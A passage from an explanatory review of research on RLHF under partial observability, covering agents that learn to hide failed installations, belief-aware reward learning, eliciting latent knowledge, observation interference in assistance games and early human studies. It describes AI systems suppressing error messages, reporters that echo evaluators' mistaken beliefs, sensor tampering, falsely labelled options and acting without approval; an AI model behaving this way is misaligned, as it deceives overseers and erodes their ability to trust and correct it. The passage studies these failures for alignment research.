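Suspicion does better than trust in all three rows, but it gives the best policy only in the first. Its advantage depends on the options available to the agent. Suppose the agent in the second row can't suppress error messages, or has never discovered how. Stopping then looks better than a logged attempt whenever 1 − 6p_H > −2.5, that is, when p_H is below about 0.58. A trusting evaluator therefore gets the best policy, while a suspicious one still gets the futile attempt and loses 3.5 by guarding against something the agent can't do.

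As with the robot hand, the difficulty is that each log can receive only one score. In the second CUDA case, that score would have to be high to reward stopping and low to discourage hiding. Emmons's idea of choosing the evaluator's belief strategically would work in the first CUDA case if the evaluator assumed that silence hid a failure more than five times in six, whatever the real frequency. But no choice of belief produces the best policy in the other two cases.

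### What happened in simulation

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training reward models on the choices of a synthetic evaluator, a formula that gave the probability of each choice based on apparent returns. The training data paired every possible trajectory with every other, which made 28 pairs in the CUDA example. The reward model learned one number for each state over 113,400 training updates, and an exact planning method then found the best policy for those numbers.

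The results matched the worked examples. When r was 1, the trained policies hid errors in the first CUDA case and made the futile logged attempt in the second. In the NumPy example, they stopped early for the trusting evaluator and logged verbosely for the sceptical one. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

Lang and colleagues then fixed the chance of success at one half and varied both the penalty and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. The NumPy results mostly matched the formula too, but in four cases the agent learned to use verbose logging where the formula predicted that it would skip the installation.

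The paper does not explain the four exceptions, but one possible cause is that the reward model scores states one by one. The apparent returns are a sum of such scores in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. In the NumPy example, a log that mentions only Python earns extra credit because NumPy might have been installed, and a visible failure should cancel that credit. But a model that scores states separately has to assign much of the credit to the state "Python installed", which the agent also passes through before a visible failure. Those failures then score too high, so attempting the installation looks less risky than it should. This would favour verbose logging over stopping, as happened in all four exceptions, but Lang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

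The simulations show that the predicted failures still occur when a reward model is actually fitted, even one that cannot represent the evaluator's judgments perfectly. They are not evidence about how people judge logs, because the synthetic evaluator follows the theory by construction. It supplies exact probabilities rather than a limited number of noisy choices, as a person would, and its suspicion stays the same however often the agent hides a failure. The planning method also considers every option, so it can't overlook suppressing errors, as a real agent might. A real user could also run a program that needs CUDA and see whether it works. Emmons suggested to Filan that developers could build tools for checking what an agent did on a computer or on the internet, though this would take both developers' and evaluators' time.

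Lang and colleagues leave open how much partial observability matters for the most advanced models, and whether it affects only weak models that cannot earn better feedback honestly. In the small CUDA example, the answer is mixed. The average loss from hiding errors is r times the chance of failure, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more skilled. But below the suspicion threshold, hiding still looks better than logging as long as the agent sometimes fails.

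### Hiding bad luck and revealing good luck

The same incentives can apply to things the agent did not cause. Lang and colleagues show this with an abstract example in which the agent's starting point is random. The example could describe a robot that starts in a cellar, a pantry or a hallway, with a camera only in the hallway. The robot can go from the cellar to the hallway directly or through the pantry, but from the pantry it can only go to the hallway.

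If the robot is out of sight for two steps, the evaluator knows that it started in the cellar and came through the pantry. If it is out of sight for one step, the evaluator considers it equally likely to have started in either room.

Suppose that time in the cellar is worth −10 because the cellar is flooded, and time in the pantry is worth 2 because there is a useful chore to do there. A robot that starts in the cellar should go through the pantry, for a total of −8 instead of −10. But that route reveals the bad start to the evaluator. Going directly to the hallway looks to the evaluator to be worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4, so training makes the robot skip the chore and hide that it started in the cellar.

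If the values are reversed, so that the cellar is worth 10 and the pantry −2, the direct route is best, with a total of 10, but it appears to be worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. The route through the pantry is worth 8 and appears to be worth 8. Training therefore makes the robot take a harmful detour to reveal its lucky start. Becoming more skilled would not remove either incentive, because the robot has no control over where it starts.

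## Inferring what evaluators want when their blind spots are known

Evaluators choose based on what they think the agent did, but standard RLHF treats their choices as judgments of what it actually did. A learning algorithm could correct for the difference if it were given an accurate model of what evaluators saw and believed. For example, if the model included the fact that people mistook a hovering robot hand for a successful grasp, the algorithm could attribute their approval to grasping. The evaluators' beliefs can be wrong as long as the algorithm models them correctly. Lang and colleagues asked how much of the true return such an algorithm could recover from unlimited comparisons. In some tasks it recovers everything that matters, and in others it can still learn to hide errors.

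### What feedback can settle

Comparisons show that the evaluator values the video of the robot hand covering the ball at 8, and the algorithm knows that they give a real grasp a probability of 0.8. If g is the value of a hidden grasp and m the value of a hidden miss, the algorithm has one equation with two unknowns:

0.8g + 0.2m = 8.

The true values, g = 10 and m = 0, fit, but so do g = 11 and m = −4, and so do g = 6 and m = 16, which would mean that the evaluator prefers a miss. Adding any amount to g is undetectable if four times that amount is subtracted from m. Lang and colleagues treat the belief B as an operation that turns true returns into apparent ones. Its *kernel*, written ker B, is the set of changes in true return that B averages to zero for every observation.

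Some of these changes may be impossible, because a return is a sum of rewards for states. Let Γ be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of rewards could produce. A hidden grasp and a hidden miss involve different states, which can have any rewards, so the image rules nothing out. But suppose the two trajectories differ only in whether a robot, out of sight, visits the kitchen or the pantry first. Without discounting, both orders collect the same rewards, so any change in the rewards changes both returns by the same amount. A change in the kernel has to raise one return and lower the other. Only a change of zero meets both conditions, so the algorithm can recover the returns.

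Theorem 5.2 generalises this. A return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ

and c is a constant, which does not affect the choice of policy. Lang and colleagues call ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes that belong to both the kernel and the image, the *ambiguity*. More feedback on the same observations cannot reduce it.

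The proof again inverts the sigmoid. If two return functions predict the same choices, they imply the same differences in apparent return. Apart from a constant, the gap between the two functions therefore averages to zero over what might lie behind each observation, so it is in the kernel. The gap is also in the image, because both functions come from rewards for states. If the evaluator sees everything, the kernel contains only zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues.

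Unlike the proof about deceptive inflation, this theorem allows random observations, such as a random sample of a log, provided that the algorithm knows which sample the evaluator saw. Random observations do not guarantee that returns can be inferred, however. Lang and colleagues describe three trajectories that produce the same three observations with different probabilities, and the third trajectory's probabilities are the average of the first two's. Someone who watched one trajectory many times could identify it from how often each observation appeared, but comparisons would still not determine its return.

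### Why quiet logging leaves no ambiguity

In the NumPy example, only two trajectories look the same to the evaluator: stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly. The algorithm can work out the value of stopping from trajectories that the evaluator sees in full.

A failed NumPy installation is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so having Python is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth 0. Stopping after Python must then be worth 0 + 1 = 1, even though no log shows this outcome unambiguously.

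The value of a quiet installation, x, follows from the log that mentions only Python. The sceptical evaluator (p_D = 0.1) values that log at 1.5 and the trusting one (p_D = 0.9) at 5.5, so their feedback implies

0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 and 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

Both equations give x = 6, the true value.

### Why two identical-looking successes leave some

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Each kind of success is worth 11, but the evaluator's choices reveal only their average. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, values of 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for one with errors suppressed would fit those choices just as well, because no trajectory reveals either value separately.

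This matters because the agent must choose between the two commands before it knows whether the installation will work. With a success rate of one half and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, logging errors is actually better by 0.5. If the algorithm shifts more than 0.5 of value from the ordinary success to the one with errors suppressed, hiding errors scores higher. An algorithm that knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly can therefore still train an agent to hide errors.

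A log that mentions only the drivers raises the same difficulty, since the evaluator's judgment of it averages the value of a hidden failure with the value of stopping. An empty log is ambiguous in the same way, because it appears both when the agent does nothing and when it tries CUDA without the drivers and hides the failure. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs, so the empty log gives the algorithm no new information. An evaluator who was more suspicious of one log than the other could be easier to learn from, because the two logs would give different equations that together determine both values.

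### A test with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations, this time giving the fitting procedure the synthetic evaluator's exact beliefs. The reward model still predicted the evaluator's choices, but now from the average return of the trajectories that could have produced each log.

| Task and belief | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
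| CUDA, succeeds half the time, p_H = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten, p_H = 0.9 | Attempts, logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time, p_D = 0.9 | Stops after Python | Attempts quietly | Attempt quietly |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time, p_D = 0.1 | Logs verbosely | Attempts quietly | Attempt quietly |

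Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware version found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute its one failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and they consider the success there to be luck. All ten training runs in that case produced the same policy, so the luck came from which compatible return functions the procedure favoured rather than from chance differences between runs. The theory guaranteed success only in the two NumPy cases. Lang and colleagues also report an example in which some compatible return functions lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

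Correcting the training does not change how the evaluator sees the result. The quiet NumPy policy still looks worse to the sceptical evaluator than verbose logging, so a customer with the same beliefs would choose the agent that logs verbosely, even though it is the worse of the two.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In practice, an algorithm would have only an estimate of the evaluator's beliefs. It would pick the return function whose apparent returns, under the estimated beliefs, come closest to those revealed by the feedback. By Theorem 5.4, small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the returns.

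Let ρ be a limit on the size of the error in the assumed beliefs. When B turns possible true returns into apparent ones, it may shrink some differences more than others. Let A be the largest factor by which it scales a return function and a the smallest. The appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper then gives the bound

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ‖G‖ × (A/a²)(12A²/a² + 1),

where ‖G‖ is the length of the list of returns, treated as a vector. The error in any policy's average return obeys the same limit. The bound holds only if ρ is no larger than A and no larger than √(A² + a²/2) − A.

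These conditions can be very demanding. If A is 1 and a is 0.1, the multiplier is about 120,000, so guaranteeing an error below 10% of ‖G‖ would require ρ to be less than one in a million. The real error may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that a roughly correct model of the evaluator is good enough.

In the NumPy example, the effect of misjudging the evaluator's trust depends on how trusting the evaluator is. If the true trust is p_D and the algorithm assumes q, it infers that a quiet installation is worth 1 + 5p_D/q. For the sceptical evaluator (p_D = 0.1), assuming 0.2 gives a value of 3.5 instead of 6. Verbose logging then looks better, and training repeats the mistake of standard RLHF. For this evaluator, training selects the quiet attempt only if q is below 0.125. For the trusting evaluator (p_D = 0.9), any q leads to the right policy. The estimate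 matters most when the evaluator gives little weight to what happened, because the algorithm then has to amplify a weak signal.

### Beliefs about features

A person reading a log of several thousand lines does not assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each feature is present in a trajectory to some degree, called its strength, and the evaluator gives each feature a weight. The true return is found by multiplying each feature's true strength by its weight and adding the results. The apparent return uses the same weights but the strengths the evaluator believes the features have. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that evaluators report apparent returns as scores, and an appendix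 covers choices.

In one of their examples, an evaluator overlooks a vulnerability. This version uses two of the example's four features, with invented weights of 5 for valid code and −20 for a vulnerability.

| Code | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 5 | −15 |
| Block 2 | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −15 | −15 |

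If the evaluator scores only Block 1, the weight of a vulnerability never affects the feedback, so an algorithm could infer any weight for it. If the inferred weight were positive, the algorithm would reward insecure code. Once the evaluator also scores Block 2, the algorithm can calculate that a vulnerability is worth −15 − 5 = −20. If it is told that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in Block 1, it can correct that block's value from 5 to −15.

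Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed to be present in the observations. In the example, the true features of Block 1 are the same as the believed features of Block 2. The evaluator must therefore sometimes believe that a vulnerability is present, but doesn't need to catch every one. Even a false alarm would reveal the weight on vulnerabilities, as long as the algorithm knew what the evaluator believed.

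Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. In another example, a child called Alice scores stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough to find the weight she gives each feature. If the algorithm already knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, three stories are enough.

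### Covering a model that nobody can write down

An algorithm still needs a list of the evaluator's features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that a different belief model can be used instead if it *covers* the true one. A model covers the true one if, for every set of weights the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the resulting scores. If the substitute is also complete, any weights within it that fit the feedback give the correct return.

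In their detailed example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns reward for pressing a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so some scenes look the same as their mirror images. The evaluator cares about where the hand is relative to the button, not about the scene's orientation. A substitute model can list every position separately and still cover the evaluator's model. Ambiguity remains if the substitute model can assign different rewards to mirror images, because a bonus for one and an equal penalty for the other cancel out in the evaluator's view. Requiring the same reward for scenes that differ only by rotation or reflection removes this ambiguity.

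A substitute model that covers the true one always has at least as much ambiguity. A richer model is more likely to cover what the evaluator thinks, but it may need more varied feedback to become complete.

For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The activity of its internal units would serve as the features. Researchers would run the model on what the evaluator saw and find weights on this activity that predict the evaluator's scores. They would then run the model on the full trajectory and apply the same weights.

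In the robot hand example, a standard reward model takes the full state as input and learns to give hovering a score of 8. Under this proposal, the reward model would receive only the video during training, and would learn that a ball that is probably held is worth 8. When later given the full state, it might represent hovering the same way as a visible miss and score it 0. This depends on the model's activations for the ambiguous video being a suitable mixture of its activations for a grasp and for a miss.

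The proposal needs a linear translation from the model's internal activity to the evaluator's features, and this translation must also carry over the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, which translate internal activity into features people can interpret, as a reason to think translating to the evaluator's features is possible. They describe carrying over the mistakes as the most speculative part.

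If the evaluator lacks information, hiding the same information from the model may be enough. If the evaluator has the information but misunderstands it, the model would have to misunderstand it in the same way. Proposed methods include prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, and using an earlier, less capable version from its training. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing what it represents internally. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is false. A model that imitated a mistaken evaluator in its answers but still represented the vulnerability internally would associate the evaluator's approval with the vulnerability.

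Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and leaves open whether a foundation model can reproduce an evaluator's beliefs, whether the resulting model would be complete, and whether training on the inferred return would produce a better agent. The earlier belief-aware experiment does not settle these questions, because its evaluator was synthetic.

### When the learner has to infer the hidden state

Zolnouri and Cayci study the reverse problem, in which the learner rather than the evaluator lacks information. A user may type "thanks" because an answer solved the problem or because they have given up. A reward model that uses only the latest message can't distinguish the two, but one that uses the conversation history might.

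The learner updates its estimate of the user's hidden state after each message. Because its model of the user is imperfect, each update adds a new error, and errors could build up over a long interaction. Zolnouri and Cayci prove, for a standard class of models, that the expected error after t steps is at most

c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ),

provided that α is less than 1. Here c grows with the inaccuracy of the learned model. The number κ_P measures how quickly the hidden state forgets its past: it is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if two current states can lead to entirely different next states. The number κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c, however long the interaction lasts.

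The condition fails in some ordinary cases. For example, if a user's goal stays fixed throughout a conversation, two users with different goals never reach the same state, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the errors may still stay small, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

The inferred reward has three sources of error: the learner's mistakes about the hidden state, sampling error, and a stabilising term that the method adds when the comparisons provide too little information about some features. None of these accounts for the evaluator being misled. A better model of the environment would reduce the learner's mistakes about the hidden state, but it would not show what the evaluator had wrongly believed.

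### The difficulty of knowing what an evaluator believes

The main objection to belief-aware training, which Lang and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody can specify a real evaluator's beliefs. Beliefs differ from person to person, and assuming that evaluators are rational is not enough to determine them, because a rational evaluator's interpretation of a log depends on how they expected the agent to behave before reading it.

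An algorithm cannot simply infer an evaluator's beliefs from the same choices it uses to infer their values. Suppose an evaluator scores the Python-only log 0.5 above the value of stopping. They might give a quiet NumPy installation a 10% chance and value it at 5 more than stopping, or give it a 50% chance and value it at only 1 more. Lang and colleagues cite work by Mindermann and Armstrong showing that a learner cannot infer both how a person makes decisions and what they value without further assumptions.

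Features are easier to describe than whole trajectories, covering removes the need for an exact description, and Theorem 5.4 allows for small errors. Researchers could also train a model to predict what evaluators believe. These points only partly answer the objection, because each still requires evidence about evaluators' beliefs beyond their choices, and neither paper collects such evidence from people.

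Showing evaluators more may be more practical than modeling their beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention research on dividing a budget between a few expensive judgments based on a full view and many cheap ones based on a partial view. In the CUDA example, a belief model would be unnecessary if the evaluator made three kinds of comparison in full view, each repeated often enough to measure their preference. They would compare an ordinary success with one where the agent suppressed errors, a decision to stop with a logged failure, and a hidden failure with a logged one. Together with the ordinary logs, these comparisons would determine every return in the task. Real tasks have far more hidden possibilities, and some evaluators could not follow the full record. Lang and colleagues therefore also suggest letting evaluators question the agent, which helps only if its answers are reliable.

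## Formal results on questioning the agent and on helpful agents that hide information

Some theorists have studied whether training on feedback can produce an agent that reports the information it has when an evaluator questions it. Others have found that an agent's best policy can involve hiding information even when it has the same goal as the human.

### Two reporters with the same training score

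In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions would stop a thief, but others would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good.

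The predictor could hardly forecast the camera's picture after tampering unless its computation represented the tampering. Such information, which the model has and the evaluators lack, is called *latent knowledge*. To extract it, developers could add a second output to the same network, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered correctly in cases people can't judge.

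Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. They agree when the diamond is clearly there or a thief clearly takes it. When a perfect fake sits on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

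Harder training cases solve only part of the problem. A person could operate the building, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates an ideal onlooker who checks for every trick people can think of. The ideal onlooker would fail only when a plan relied on something nobody understands, such as an unknown effect in the camera's electronics, and nobody could label such a case. AI assistants could teach people about such effects, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that training a model to exploit an effect may take far fewer resources than training a model to explain it.

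### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into a theorem. They represent the training environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables affect others. Some variables describe the world, some are the agent's decisions, and some are rewards.

In the main example, an agent answers questions about the weather. The agent and its developers read the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but no instrument records it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none to the reward. Developers can judge an answer about sunshine only by what they infer from the reports.

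An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time can always be honest and still occasionally be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, truthful and honest answers coincide once an agent has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough to use it. Rewarding true answers then encourages honesty, as long as the evaluator can recognise the truth.

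A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of choosing training situations and a learning algorithm. Such a strategy depends only on the agent's behaviour if it uses the agent's answers and what the developers can observe, but no information about how the agent arrived at them. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. A strategy is *indifferent between robustly capable agents* if, for all the developers know, it might produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training situations.

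The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, in the sense that their best guess always agrees with the best guess available to the agent.
2. An agent that aims to give the most probable answer and an agent that aims to give the evaluator's answer then respond identically throughout training and earn the same reward.
3. If the evaluator errs in some situation outside training, the two agents answer differently there.
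4. Both agents are robustly capable on the training situations, so an indifferent strategy may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues describe a wind gauge that jams after training. A jammed rain gauge can illustrate how the theorem applies to sunshine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sun shines on 40% of days, that a reading of no rain raises the probability of sun to 80%, and that the other measurements add no further information. While the gauge works, an honest agent and a simulator both answer "sunny" when it shows no rain. Later the gauge jams at "no rain", and the agent learns of the fault but the evaluator doesn't. The honest agent ignores the reading, puts the probability of sun at 40%, and answers "not sunny". The simulator answers "sunny", because the evaluator would still put the probability at 80%.

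The outlook is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then a simulator, if the agent's answer affects only its reward and certain other conditions hold. In the robot hand example, suppose the evaluator can't see the grasp and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the hand is holding the ball. With no way to check the hand's answer, the evaluator would mark "yes, I am holding the ball" as correct whether or not it was true, so questioning the hand would train it to say yes. Random mistakes do less harm, because the agent gains nothing by trying to imitate them.

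### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that a training strategy might produce any agent that does perfectly in training. If some dishonest agent does perfectly, the conclusion follows almost at once. Friedl and colleagues add a precise account of when such an agent exists. They summarise the result as showing that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the formal statement is narrower because it covers only indifferent strategies. A learning algorithm that sees only behaviour might still favour simpler solutions, and so not be indifferent. The theorem also does not give the probability that training will produce a simulator.

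One way to favour honest solutions is to penalise features of the reporter's internal computation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several such penalties and found a possible failure for each. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator if translating a few concepts is simpler than imitating a whole person, but translation could become the more complex task if the predictor is large enough. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but they thought it was more promising because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. Consistency checks might expose a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could have detected it, but a reporter might also learn to keep its false answers consistent. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples do not show that the penalties would fail on ordinary models.

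Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity, to provide feedback during training. Other researchers have changed the training data instead. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to adopt an honest persona, using data written by a second model that knows whether biased instructions produced a given answer. A reviewer who saw only the answer would not know this, so imitating such a reviewer is no longer the easiest way to do well. But the model could still learn to imitate the better-informed second model, just as a reporter could imitate the ideal onlooker.

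*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality and telling it which level applies. The hope is that the model can then act in deployment as an ideal evaluator would want. This too relies on the model generalising correctly beyond its training cases.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. If an advanced model predicted the camera's picture without any concept matching "diamond", it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer about the diamond.

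### An agent that shares the human's goals

An agent trained on apparent return may hide a failed installation because the evaluator's opinion determines its reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting without that motive. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what is rewarded, so the assistant has to learn it. In the partially observable version, each may also see things that the other does not. The paper mostly studies optimal pairs of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, that together earn the highest expected reward.

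An assistant that shares the human's reward can have a reason to reveal its own errors. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would give an average reward of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the log shows that the installation worked, and the average reward rises to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will sometimes show that it failed.

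Emmons and colleagues define hiding by comparing actions that differ only in what the human sees. An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state of the world. Deleting lines from a list is interference, since anyone with the full list could make the shorter one. Skipping a slow safety check is not interference if the check would also have delayed the work, because running it and skipping it would then have different effects on the world.

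### Shortening a list to pass on information

An optimal assistant may still interfere, even when the human plays optimally. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. If five are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

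Each removal, taken as a single action, destroys information. But if the user knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the short list which versions will work, which they could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what the human can infer from the assistant's behavior. They prove that there is always an optimal pair that avoids interference in this second sense, although in games like this one every optimal pair includes interfering actions.

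Emmons and colleagues also prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can keep calibrated beliefs about the world even when the assistant interferes. The human can treat the assistant as part of the environment, work out how likely each observation would be in each possible state, and update by the rules of probability. Interference may leave the human more uncertain, but it does not make their probabilities wrong on average, which is why the paper avoids the word "deception". Calibrated probabilities over the assistant's possible policies can replace knowledge of the exact policy, but if training keeps changing the policy, the human also needs to know how it changes.

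A user who knows none of this may believe that the versions missing from the short list are unavailable. They would still install a working version, but they would be wrong about what else they could have installed.

### Hiding facts to learn a preference or simplify a choice

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers on a shared cluster, one with an Intel CPU and one with an AMD CPU. Later, the assistant will have to choose for the user between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs). Getting the preferred brand now is worth 1, and getting the preferred kind of machine later is worth 10.

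If the assistant describes both machines accurately, the user picks their preferred brand, and the assistant learns nothing about whether they prefer CPUs or GPUs. If each preference is equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead falsely labels one of the machines as a GPU machine, it can learn which kind the user prefers from their choice. The user then gets their preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant makes the right choice later, for a higher expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

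The third reason is that a human who makes mistakes can choose worse when given more information. In this example, a user chooses between two flags (options) for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show either the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which indicates only which flag is better. The user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

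With the manual, the user picks the better flag 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. The average value is 0.5 × 0.731 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86. With the summary, the user expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average of about 3.93. The optimal assistant therefore withholds the manual, even though the assistant and the user know the same things.

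Emmons and colleagues attribute this to people being more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation does not include the manual's length. The summary does better because users who learn that little is at stake choose more carelessly. The result also depends on β. When β is 0.5, the manual does better, averaging about 3.71 against the summary's 3.52. Whether an assistant should simplify a real user's choice would depend on how that person makes mistakes.

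Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with one attribute that the human could see and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from the human. When the assistant saw none of the second attributes, each additional hidden product reduced the average payoff. As it saw more of them, hiding more products became worthwhile, but only up to a point, because the human could not use their own information about a hidden product. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, so that the assistant in effect made the choice. The simulation ran 30,000 trials per setting and used a formula in place of the human.

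An auditor who knows only that an assistant shortened a list or withheld a manual cannot conclude that its goals conflict with the user's. The auditor also needs to know what the assistant knew, what else it could have done, and whether the user ended up better off. But the results do not excuse such behaviour in real systems. Optimal pairs are extremely hard to compute in general, and an assistant that falsely labels a machine because it has misjudged the user's interests does harm without ill intent.

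### When asking and telling help

Most of these reasons disappear if the assistant and the user can talk freely. An assistant that can tell the user which CUDA versions are compatible has no need to shorten the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. If messages can go both ways, this holds even when the human takes every observation at face value and makes each choice for its immediate reward. The user can then state a preference for CPUs or GPUs.

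The false label would also be unnecessary if the user played optimally. The user could choose the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs, whatever the brands, but the user and the agent would have to agree on this code beforehand. A user who never makes mistakes would do at least as well with the manual as with the summary. The agent would still have a reason to shorten the CUDA list, however, because even an optimal user would not know which versions are compatible. Real messages also take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

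A message also has to change what the human does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator can't see. The planned grasp would lose 840 if the shelf is broken and gain 430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is broken, so expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed even if the robot asked for a review. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both sides understood a request for review as a warning, the operator would stop the robot, and they would lose 100 instead of 840.

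*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant that shares the human's goals may even act without waiting for approval. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting some files and knows whether the code is old or modern. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

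| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. However, Garber and colleagues prove that a limited communication channel can make the optimal assistant defer to the user less often, even though it never lowers the expected payoff.

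In all these games, the human can trust the assistant's messages because both want the same outcome. Training on feedback from a partial view does not guarantee this shared goal. An agent that has learned to maximise apparent return could use the same channel to tell the evaluator anything they would believe.

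## Studies with human evaluators

The theorems take an evaluator's beliefs as given. Experiments with people measure how often those beliefs are wrong and whether training an agent for approval makes them wrong more often.

### Judging answers and programs against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that compared small language models, with seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

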